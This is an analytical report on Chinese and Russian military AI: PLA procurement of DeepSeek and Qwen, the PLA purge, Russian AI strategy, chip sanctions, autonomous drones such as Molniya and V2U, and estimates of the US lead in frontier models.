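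A request for a product shows that someone in the PLA with a budget wanted it, but not that the product worked. Suppose a naval unit requests software to recognise submarines by their sound. Six months later, the supplier delivers a program that does very well on the recordings the navy provided. At sea, it mistakes a passing trawler for a submarine, and the navy never uses it again. The request and the contract would still appear in the CSET researchers' data and look like progress. The data can also understate progress, because if the detector worked well, the navy would have a good reason to keep the next contract secret.

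The study has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. "AI-related" is a broad label that includes virtual reality, data storage and some satellite algorithms that may involve only orbital mechanics. The researchers assumed that requests about the sea had a military purpose, although fishing fleets also need information about currents. They did not count the requests in each category, so their view of where the PLA concentrates its effort is a judgement. Outsiders cannot easily check it because the documents have disappeared from the internet and the researchers withheld the references.

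### DeepSeek and Qwen

The requests from 2023 and 2024 mostly predate the PLA's enthusiasm for DeepSeek, which began in 2025. That year Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders indicating the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of such documents in six months. But the PLA's procurement platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, or several million over the same period.

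In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one request from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for its use in propaganda and "psychological attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, to run DeepSeek and Qwen in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they cannot tell how many chips the PLA obtained.

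In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives added more examples in a joint report with a political purpose. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want American companies and government agencies to stop using Chinese models, and their press release is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare the models to the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress later paid billions to remove. Most of the report is about American companies such as Airbnb, and it discusses the PLA to argue that buying from the same developers is dangerous.

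The evidence about the PLA consists largely of its own notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu models for a military office network. In January 2026 it wanted servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek for an "intelligent command information system", and in July it wanted either model to help write medical records. Another July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise hacking, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a cyber-range notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The two notices may well belong to the same project, in which case they are not separate evidence.

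The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

None of this by itself shows that DeepSeek and Alibaba work for the PLA. In May the PLA consulted suppliers on a project to run four families of Chinese models on a network with no connection to the internet. Anyone can run an open-weight model this way without the developer's agreement or knowledge. American developers' work has also been useful to the PLA without their agreement. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese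 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### In service, on trial and on parade

The PLA has drones in service, and Japan's defence ministry regularly reports them flying near Japan's southern islands. The number of drones is a poor measure of autonomy, the ability to do a task such as finding a target without human control, because a drone with a pilot on the ground need not contain much AI. Cameras that recognise faces and number plates are better examples of AI in ordinary use. Chinese companies have sold these to police forces for years, and a base commander who orders some is buying a finished product. Another example is a PLA hospital that announced in early 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to suggest treatments to its doctors.

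Much of the rest appears to be still in testing. Rainbow UAV Technology, a state-owned company that makes armed drones, won a contract to develop a way of measuring how well a new sensing device performs on one of its aircraft, which suggests that the buyer does not yet know whether the device works. Jamestown reports that the military has begun some trials of DeepSeek and similar models. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, are probably still being tested too. State companies advertise the software, but PLA units keep asking for better communications between the drones, which suggests that the problem is not solved.

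China's military parade in September 2025 prominently featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft intended to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can show that China has built an aircraft, or at least a realistic model of one, but not how well the software flies it when an enemy is jamming its radio. Parades have also always been staged partly for foreign visitors.

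*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably measure how far the PLA has built AI into its forces. PLA researchers treat an AI "command brain", which would help direct a whole battle, as a distant goal.

### What Chinese experts doubt

Some of the best evidence of the PLA's difficulties comes from Chinese specialists writing for each other. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. Specialists employed by the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, and specialists in the arms industry wrote another 16. Many of the specialists thought that the PLA was behind the American military. They worried about how it collected and managed data, the quality of its best sensors, and its weak standards for testing. They also feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians,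 fire on friendly forces or escalate a war.

Authors who criticise the PLA in print take a professional risk, so if anything they probably understated its problems. But many of them did not work for the PLA and may not have known about its secret projects.

The articles all predate DeepSeek, and the PLA can now download far better language models than any available then. These models help with translation, summaries and writing software, but they help less with the articles' main complaints. Training data from the internet includes few recordings of submarines, for example, so somebody still has to make them. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judges that the PLA has probably recognised the limits of general-purpose models for intelligence work and is prioritising specialised ones. The requests for ocean data look like attempts to fill the gaps. Nouwens, writing three years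 after the last of the articles, still lists trustworthy data, talent and reliability among the main obstacles. In July 2026 Xi was still calling for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation".

War would supply some of the missing data, but China fought its last one in 1979, against Vietnam, with border clashes continuing through the 1980s. The PLA trains with Russian units, which have more recent combat experience. It also hopes to fill the gap with AI simulations, which would train officers and generate data for the future command brain. This is somewhat circular, because a simulated American admiral does what Chinese programmers expect an American admiral to do. A system that learns from such battles may be least prepared for the surprises that real combat would have exposed it to.

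### The purge and the problem of command

The PLA is also losing the few experienced commanders it had. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). The purge has reduced the commission from seven members in 2022 to two: Xi, who is not a soldier, and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. It has also removed more than 100 senior officers below them, many over corruption in buying equipment.

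Requests that mentioned DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025 as the purge deepened, even though the purge ought to slow the adoption of AI. Somebody has to decide which of the six-month experiments deserve substantial funding, and an official who has watched colleagues go to prison over procurement may avoid deciding.

Lim thinks that Xi distrusts his commanders, and so removes some and hopes that machines will make up for the weaknesses of the rest. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a remedy for poor judgement in its officer corps. Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues, the leadership could use AI command to bypass officers who might be disloyal.

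The PLA's public position, by contrast, is that a human commander must always decide. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI of any kind grew slightly more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The search shows what the commission has wanted officers to read, but it cannot show what they really think. China has taken a similar position in diplomacy, as in the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement.

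The Party also has a political reason to be wary of military AI. The PLA is the Party's army, and the Party controls it by promoting, watching and punishing people. None of these methods works on software. Xi might still like a system that lets a few loyal people in Beijing direct the whole army, but it would depend on reports from lower ranks. If frightened officers exaggerate how well their exercises went, the software will be trained on those exaggerated results. The PLA also wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemy, but it loses some of that speed whenever a decision has to wait for a trusted human.

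Nouwens warns that AI command would raise the risk of escalation, because other governments would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it used. An American president who moved a fleet as a warning would have to consider how a program trained on news reports and social media might interpret the move.

### Is the PLA reacting to the United States?

Spending on weapons that counter a rival's is one sign of an arms race rather than parallel modernisation, and the PLA does a fair amount of it. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA persistently focuses on American strengths, especially in its requests for ways to find ships and submarines and to counter satellites. The US Navy gives China more reason to worry about quiet submarines than any other navy does. The PLA also studies how Americans fight. The 1991 Gulf War convinced its leaders that networks and precision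 weapons had changed warfare, and did much to start the drive for informatisation.

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran seems to be having a similar effect. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a *PLA Daily* commentary called the war a "turning point". The newspaper argued that armed forces had for the first time used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets and assessing the results. The commentary urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, above all to recognise threats early and predict what an enemy intends.

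The commentary is a reaction to the war, but it supports something the PLA had been doing for years. Xi had called for intelligentisation in 2017, long before the war. People who already want a bigger programme tend to find support for it in foreign conflicts, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. The commentary would be stronger evidence if the PLA's plans or spending had changed after the war.

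Xi's instructions of July 2026 do not suggest a sudden change. At a Politburo study session, he called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The report names no rival, though a public summary of a Politburo meeting is unlikely to include war plans. It focuses on the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027, the Party's absolute leadership and the fight against corruption, all of which would matter to Xi even if the United States had no AI.

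McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 AI-related contract notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, while their stated value rose by 12.5 per cent. These figures show only one year of growth in public contracts, and nothing ties that growth to an American decision.

Premise 1 therefore holds for the PLA, which wants AI for military advantage, much of it over the United States. The evidence probably shows a long modernisation that would have happened anyway, with a growing part aimed at American forces. It does not show a crash programme, or that the PLA has closed the gap in the areas where it feels weakest.

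The PLA's requests for AI are enough to start a security dilemma. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in ways to deceive Chinese sensors and speed up its own purchases of AI. This is a sensible response to the requests, and the PLA will presumably respond by asking for better sensors. Chinese officers can sincerely regard a system for finding American submarines near Taiwan as defensive, while American officers see it as preparation for an invasion, and the Americans are right if China does intend to invade.

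## Russia's AI programme and its use in the war in Ukraine

Russia features in the argument that AI is a race between nations largely because of one remark by Vladimir Putin. It hardly competes in frontier models, as its government has more or less admitted. However, its armed forces have put simple AI into cheap drones, which they launch against Ukraine by the thousand and have improved quickly.

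### A talk to students

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region to students about to choose careers. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's transcript of the opening remarks, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin warned the students that they would have to compete with countries "with larger populations and with more advanced technology".

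Putin said that whichever country led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017) also reports his less often quoted remarks that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. He sounds as if he expected another country to win. Putin also predicted that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have to surrender, but in Ukraine both sides have lost enormous numbers of drones and neither has surrendered.

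The remark is good evidence that Putin thought AI was important, but it is not evidence that Russia was good at it. Russia did not have a national AI strategy until two years later.

By November 2026 Putin had become more cautious. In a speech reported by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik in *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He added that the most advanced models are increasingly expensive and that the banks lending to such projects might not get their money back. Putin has an obvious motive for calling frontier models a bad investment, since Russia cannot afford them, but the 2017 remark should still not be quoted as Russian policy without this later one.

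### The state programme

Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in October 2019. The strategy presented AI mainly as a source of economic growth and better living standards, and did not directly mention defence. This omission means little, because Russia plans its weapons in a separate, secret ten-year State Armament Programme. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the next programme give AI a large role.

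In November 2023 Putin promised a much more ambitious strategy, complaining that some Western search systems and AI models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). The revised strategy followed in February 2024. The fullest account of it in English is Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the revised strategy, the government names the United States and China as the leaders and acknowledges that Russia has limited access to advanced computing. It therefore plans to apply others' algorithms and models in Russian industry, administration and defence.

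| Measure | Starting figure | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| National computing capacity | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| AI services sold per year | 12 billion roubles ($150 million) | 60 billion roubles ($760 million) |
| Corporate investment in AI per year | 123 billion roubles ($1.5 billion) | 850 billion roubles ($11 billion) |
| AI specialists graduating per year | 3,048 | 15,500 |

In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which he described as vital to the country's sovereignty (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). A decree of 26 February 2026 established it as a presidential commission. According to Meduza, an independent Russian news site in exile, the commission's members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the finance minister, the chief executive of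 Sberbank and a former executive of Yandex (*Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard*, 2026). The decree required every regional governor to set up a similar commission by June.

At a Kremlin meeting on 10 April 2026, Putin said Russia should have its own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. He wanted them to be "globally competitive" and as sovereign as possible, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He also tied them to defence, arguing that only a country with its own language models can guarantee its security. Russia had a commission by then, but the government still had to work out how to fund the programme with money from the state, private companies and the defence sector, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development*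 (2026).

Sberbank and Yandex do most of Russia's AI development. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, is mostly state-owned. It develops the GigaChat models and runs the yearly conference at which Putin usually speaks about AI. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9 per cent of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine, makes the Alice assistant and the model behind it.

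In July 2026 Putin signed a law on large AI models, defined as those with at least a billion parameters. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the law creates two favoured classes, "sovereign" and "national", and lets the government exclude all other models from sensitive uses such as state information systems. A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage of development, while a national one may contain foreign open-source parts. The law places few other requirements on developers. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law ignored security, gave citizens almost no protection and would entrench Sberbank and Yandex.

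### Money, chips and electricity

When the parliamentary committee chairman Sergey Boyarsky presented the law, he said that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. The figures in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), from bne IntelliNews, a business news site that covers emerging markets, make this hard to believe. All Russian companies together have between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were expected to make at least $635 billion of capital investments in 2026. The American figure also includes buildings and Amazon's warehouses, but if only a tenth of it went on AI hardware, the four companies would still be spending at least 25 times as much as all Russian companies combined.

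The target of one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, is modest too. Reaching it takes roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the high precision that scientists need for weather forecasts, but only about a thousand at the lower precision common in AI training. One campus near Memphis, belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, draws 1.3 gigawatts, enough for several hundred thousand H100s. All of Russia's data centres, including those not used for AI, have a combined capacity of between 1.2 and 1.7 gigawatts.

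The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to Russia since 2022. For a while, Russian companies got round the ban through intermediaries. Reporting from 2024, cited by CSIS, traced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to Russia through Indian exporters, some of them drug makers. bne IntelliNews, relying on the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, reports that this grey market has since collapsed, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier Russian plan to build up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 of the banned chips.

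China is the obvious alternative source of chips. During Putin's visit there in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said that the bank hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. But Chinese suppliers serve Chinese customers first, and Reuters (2026) reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all trying to buy Huawei's best chip, which is weaker than Nvidia's H200. Russia's own Baikal AI chips are due in 2029 or 2030 and are already behind Nvidia's current products.

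Electricity is also scarce, at least around Moscow, where most AI developers work and utilities are refusing to connect new data centres. Putin wants to solve this with nuclear power, and NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports a speech he gave on the subject in November 2025. A year later he ordered the development of large and small reactors for AI. A new reactor usually takes most of a decade to build, so this will do little to help meet the 2030 targets.

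It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from sanctions. They explain the shortage of chips, but Russia was not a leader in large models before 2022 either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also blames the war itself and the emigration of large numbers of specialists. Its best example is Nebius, a successful computing company that Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, runs from the Netherlands. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* puts more weight on institutions than on talent. It draws on the American historian Loren Graham, who argued that Russians invent a great deal but rarely turn their inventions into successful products.

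### Russian models and the frontier

Most Russian models would not count as sovereign under the new law. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main ones and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Yandex says in its documentation that it used Qwen. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Yandex started from Qwen's weights instead of random ones, which cut the time for a full training run roughly tenfold. This is sensible engineering, and many American companies also build on Qwen. But it means that Alibaba did much of the training, and that Yandex depends on Alibaba to keep publishing its models.

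GigaChat is more Russian, though its developers acknowledge that DeepSeek's V3 model inspired its design. It is also weaker. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, reports that GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.67 on MERA, a set of tests in Russian, and ranked sixth. A successor submitted nine months later scored 0.712 but ranked 22nd (MERA, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra*, 2026). The ranks depend partly on how many models people have entered. Still, many other models overtook GigaChat even as it improved, on tests in Russian, where it ought to have an advantage.

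Russian businesses are nevertheless using more AI, and their use of rented AI chips grew sixfold in a year. This growth fits the government's strategy of applying other people's technology, but it is not evidence that Russia might reach AGI before the United States. Russia has had hardly any AI rules and has still fallen behind, which shows that light regulation alone does not produce strong models.

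### What the armed forces promised and what the war showed

Before 2022, the Russian arms industry advertised far more advanced military AI than it has since produced. CSIS gives the example of Kronshtadt, a maker of large drones. At the 2021 Dubai Airshow, Kronshtadt showed a workstation with software meant to combine data from a drone's sensors, map the ground in three dimensions and take over much of the operator's work. It also promoted Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. If the enemy shot down one of the smaller drones, the others would divide its tasks among themselves.

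Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down the Orion drone, Kronshtadt's main product. Specialists who examined the wrecks found ordinary American commercial electronics and no onboard computer suited to advanced AI. CSIS concludes that Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with a little automated help. In 2023 Kronshtadt brought in another company to write swarm software, and in 2024 it had only a revised airframe to show for Grom. By August 2025 people in the industry thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

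Nobody has confirmed that Russia has used a swarm of the kind Kronshtadt described. CSIS takes this as a strong sign that none exists, because Russia has been willing to try half-finished weapons in combat. The inference seems fair for a system meant for use over Ukraine, where people can recover and study the wrecks, but it would be much weaker for software in a Russian headquarters.

The army was no better prepared for small drones. It invaded Ukraine with too few of them and no organised training in how to fly them, and many commanders, shaped by earlier wars, were slow to see that drones mattered.

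### How drones became more autonomous

Russia made its drones more autonomous mainly because of jamming. A cheap drone depends on two radio signals, one from navigation satellites that gives its position and one that carries video to the operator and commands back. A jammer drowns out either signal with noise. Engineers responded by moving one task after another from the operator to the drone.

Navigation is the most basic of these tasks. A drone that has lost its satellite signal can measure its height above the ground with a laser and follow a flight profile based on the terrain. This gets it to roughly the right area, but someone or something still has to find a target there.

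Russia's target-recognition software came partly from civilian work. ZALA Aero, a company tied to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes drones that inspect energy facilities and look for forest fires. Its IRRA software runs on the drone, picks out anything unusual in the video and sends the operator a marked picture with coordinates. ZALA also makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes). A Lancet operator told an interviewer about a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the last moments of an attack. CSIS infers from the name that Ira and IRRA are the same software, which is plausible, but there is little other evidence for it.

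People still make the main decisions in a typical Lancet attack. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where an operator chooses a target and sends its position and picture to the Lancet. ZALA has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage of one such strike thought a person was steering the Lancet, although hits on such fast targets might suggest that the software can steer the final approach by itself.

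Russia's most widely used form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself over the last stretch of its flight. The best example is Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. Once the operator has locked on to a target, such as a truck, the drone's computer follows the moving patch of contrast in its camera picture and corrects the flight path until it hits, even if a jammer near the truck cuts the video link. A jammer that works only at close range therefore comes too late, because the operator has already chosen the target. However, the software does not recognise the patch as a truck, and it might well follow a bus that drove between the drone and the truck at the wrong moment.

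The other common way to counter jamming is to steer the drone through a long optical fibre that unrolls behind it. The fibre's weight reduces the drone's range and explosive load, while a small computer adds little weight.

According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of Molniya now has basic AI of this sort. The drone's price started at about $300 and rises to about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even if every Molniya-2 had cost $5,000, the total would have been $11 million, a little over half the cost of the Lancets.

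### The V2U

The last task to hand over to AI is choosing the target. CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" done this with the V2U, a small drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. If so, the V2U is a fully autonomous weapon in combat use.

The strongest evidence that V2U drones select their own targets is that those recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other means of communication. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered that June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have sent them commands. The later drones did have a camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and, reportedly, YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds objects in pictures. Nobody could have steered them after launch, so their software must have selected whatever they attacked, unless someone entered the target beforehand.

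The evidence for coordination is weaker. Observers have seen six or seven V2Us flying in formation, scattering when air defences hit one of them and then regrouping. The drones have coloured wing markings, and CSIS infers, but cannot confirm, that they use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings.

CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. It treats this as a collective decision by the drones. But V2Us that were recovered one and two months later still had modems, so an operator may have taken part. The later version without modems is much better evidence of autonomy, though it does not show how often the V2U picks the right target. Much of the information about the drone comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to the wrecks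 and an interest in showing how dangerous the V2U is.

CSIS concludes that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge", which means that some drones can finish a task on their own. Simple terminal guidance is common. One type of drone can probably choose its own targets. There is no evidence of the large coordinated systems that Kronshtadt advertised.

### Garages, schools and factories

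Molniya came from a loose network of volunteers and civilian engineers who call themselves the "people's" defence industry. They built early versions in garages and improved them with advice from soldiers at the front. Hundreds of similar projects achieved little. Once Molniya had proved useful, the state paid for mass production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. Molniya seems to be an exception to Graham's rule about Russian inventions, perhaps because the army desperately needed it and could see within weeks whether it worked.

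Training developed in the same way. In 2022 an entrepreneur, Mikhail Filippov, founded Project Archangel, a group of drone engineers that also runs a training course. It now has centres in about twenty Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people. Its instructors change the courses as tactics change, and its engineers get quick feedback from the people who use their equipment. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up its own version, Rubicon, which is both an elite combat unit and a school. Ukrainian units then noticed Russian operators getting better at attacking antennas, satellite terminals and the drones that Ukraine uses as bombers. In 2025 Russia established a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its core.

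CSIS considers training more decisive than hardware. But the ordinary army falls far short of Rubicon's standard, and some contract soldiers reach the front after only three weeks of training.

The government wants to make all this permanent. Under a draft strategy for unmanned aviation, Russia would produce 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, and would need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030. These figures are targets, like those for the Chinese investment funds. Officials present much of the programme as civilian, so it is hard to tell how many of the drones would go to the army. Youth organisations teach schoolchildren to fly drones in exercises that imitate combat.

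### Foreign parts

Western sanctions have hurt Russian drones much less than Russian language models. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of more than 5,350 foreign components from captured Russian weapons. From this database, CSIS selected the 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69 per cent of the memory units, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total.

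These figures classify each part by where its manufacturer has its head office, not by who sold it to Russia. The processors include any that could in theory run AI, whether or not they did. The selection leaves out motors and batteries. In the V2U these are Chinese, as is the board that holds its Nvidia computer. According to CSIS, Western chips have reached Russia mainly through China since 2022. Russian drones therefore depend on American-designed chips and on China letting those chips through.

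Export controls work better on the large chips used to train frontier models than on the small computers used in drones. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of large chips, which are expensive, hard to hide and need a great deal of electricity. The computer in a V2U drone fits in a pocket, and ordinary customers buy the same model for robots and industrial cameras. No government could keep every such part out of Russia without shutting down much of the world's trade in electronics.

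Russia lags far behind in frontier models but learns quickly in AI for drones because the two have different requirements. Frontier models require money and chips that Russia lacks, and combat experience does not replace them. A drone that follows a truck needs a small computer, free software and many pictures of trucks, preferably filmed from above in bad weather. The war supplies those pictures every day and lets developers test each new version immediately. The Lancet's makers appear to have retrained its software on larger collections of such pictures. The PLA has far better access to AI but no comparable source of data.

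Premise 1 is therefore true of Russia in a limited sense. Russia is building military AI, but most of what it has put into service is a response to Ukrainian jamming, and Ukraine's engineers are adapting in turn. This looks more like an arms race than anything between the PLA and the Pentagon, but Russia's competitor is Ukraine, not the United States. An American government worried about it would have little reason to subsidise larger language models. CSIS recommends training more drone operators and opening test ranges where the armed forces can jam signals freely, because American rules on radio frequencies make such tests slow to arrange.

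### What Russia and China exchange

Russian and Chinese officials have discussed military AI since at least February 2024, when both sides mentioned talks on "doctrinal approaches" to it. Huawei works with Russian universities and companies, and the Russian arms group Rostec has sent engineering students to China to learn about AI in robotics and aircraft engine design. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that even Russia's most capable private companies now build their AI on Chinese foundations. China talks about limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russia wants as few limits as possible.

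Claims of direct Chinese help with weapons are harder to check, because many rest on anonymous sources. In September 2024 two unnamed people at a European intelligence agency told Reuters that Russia was producing a long-range attack drone, the Garpiya, with Chinese engines and parts. A year later two unnamed European security officials told Reuters that Chinese drone specialists had visited the Garpiya's manufacturer more than half a dozen times. Reuters saw documents that supported both accounts. China's foreign ministry said it did not know of any such cooperation.

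Russia has less technology to offer in return, but it does have recent experience of war. In 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, analysed about 800 pages of contracts and other papers released by an anonymous group of hackers. According to these papers, Russia agreed in 2023 to equip a Chinese airborne battalion and train its soldiers, partly in Russia and partly in China. The institute thought the papers looked genuine but that someone might have altered or removed parts of them. They do not prove that the training took place, and they mostly concern armoured vehicles, parachutes and command equipment. There is still no public evidence that Russians are teaching the PLA to fight with AI-guided drones, which is probably the skill it would value most.

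## How large the lead is and what it is worth

The United States leads China in AI by most measures, but 2026 estimates of the gap between their best models range from a couple of weeks to nine months. The size of the gap matters because premise 2 holds that the rival is close enough to take the lead if the leading country slows down. Premise 3, that falling behind would do serious and lasting harm, depends on what a country could do with its lead before the rival caught up. Russia is too far behind in frontier models to affect either premise.

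### More than one lead

The American lead looks largest in compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their machines, so China's true share may be quite different. The study also counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia add to Malaysia's share.

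American companies also attract far more private money. American private investment reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's latest AI Index (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). In the previous year's index, it was nearly twelve times the Chinese figure. China probably leads in public investment, at tens of billions of dollars a year, but this is much too little to close the gap.

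Neither country is clearly ahead in using AI across the economy. The Stanford index ranks China first in robots, which fits its government's emphasis on factories. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that at least 700 million people worldwide used leading AI systems every week, but that number doesn't measure how much work the AI does.

Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments has a reliable count of the military AI systems in service. American forces have recent experience of using AI in combat, and many Chinese specialists have thought the PLA was behind. China's drone industry is much larger, which would matter in a long war.

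### Months between models

Most estimates of the lead in months come from a few evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models for the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work, and NDTV (2026) reported its latest comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

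| Evaluator | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each time, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

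CAISI's method, item response theory, comes from school exams. A statistician has a table of right and wrong answers, and must work out from it both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as pupils. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models' capability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and every additional 200 points of capability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the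 time.

CAISI converts the lead from points into months by finding when American models were last at DeepSeek's level. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, performed about as well.

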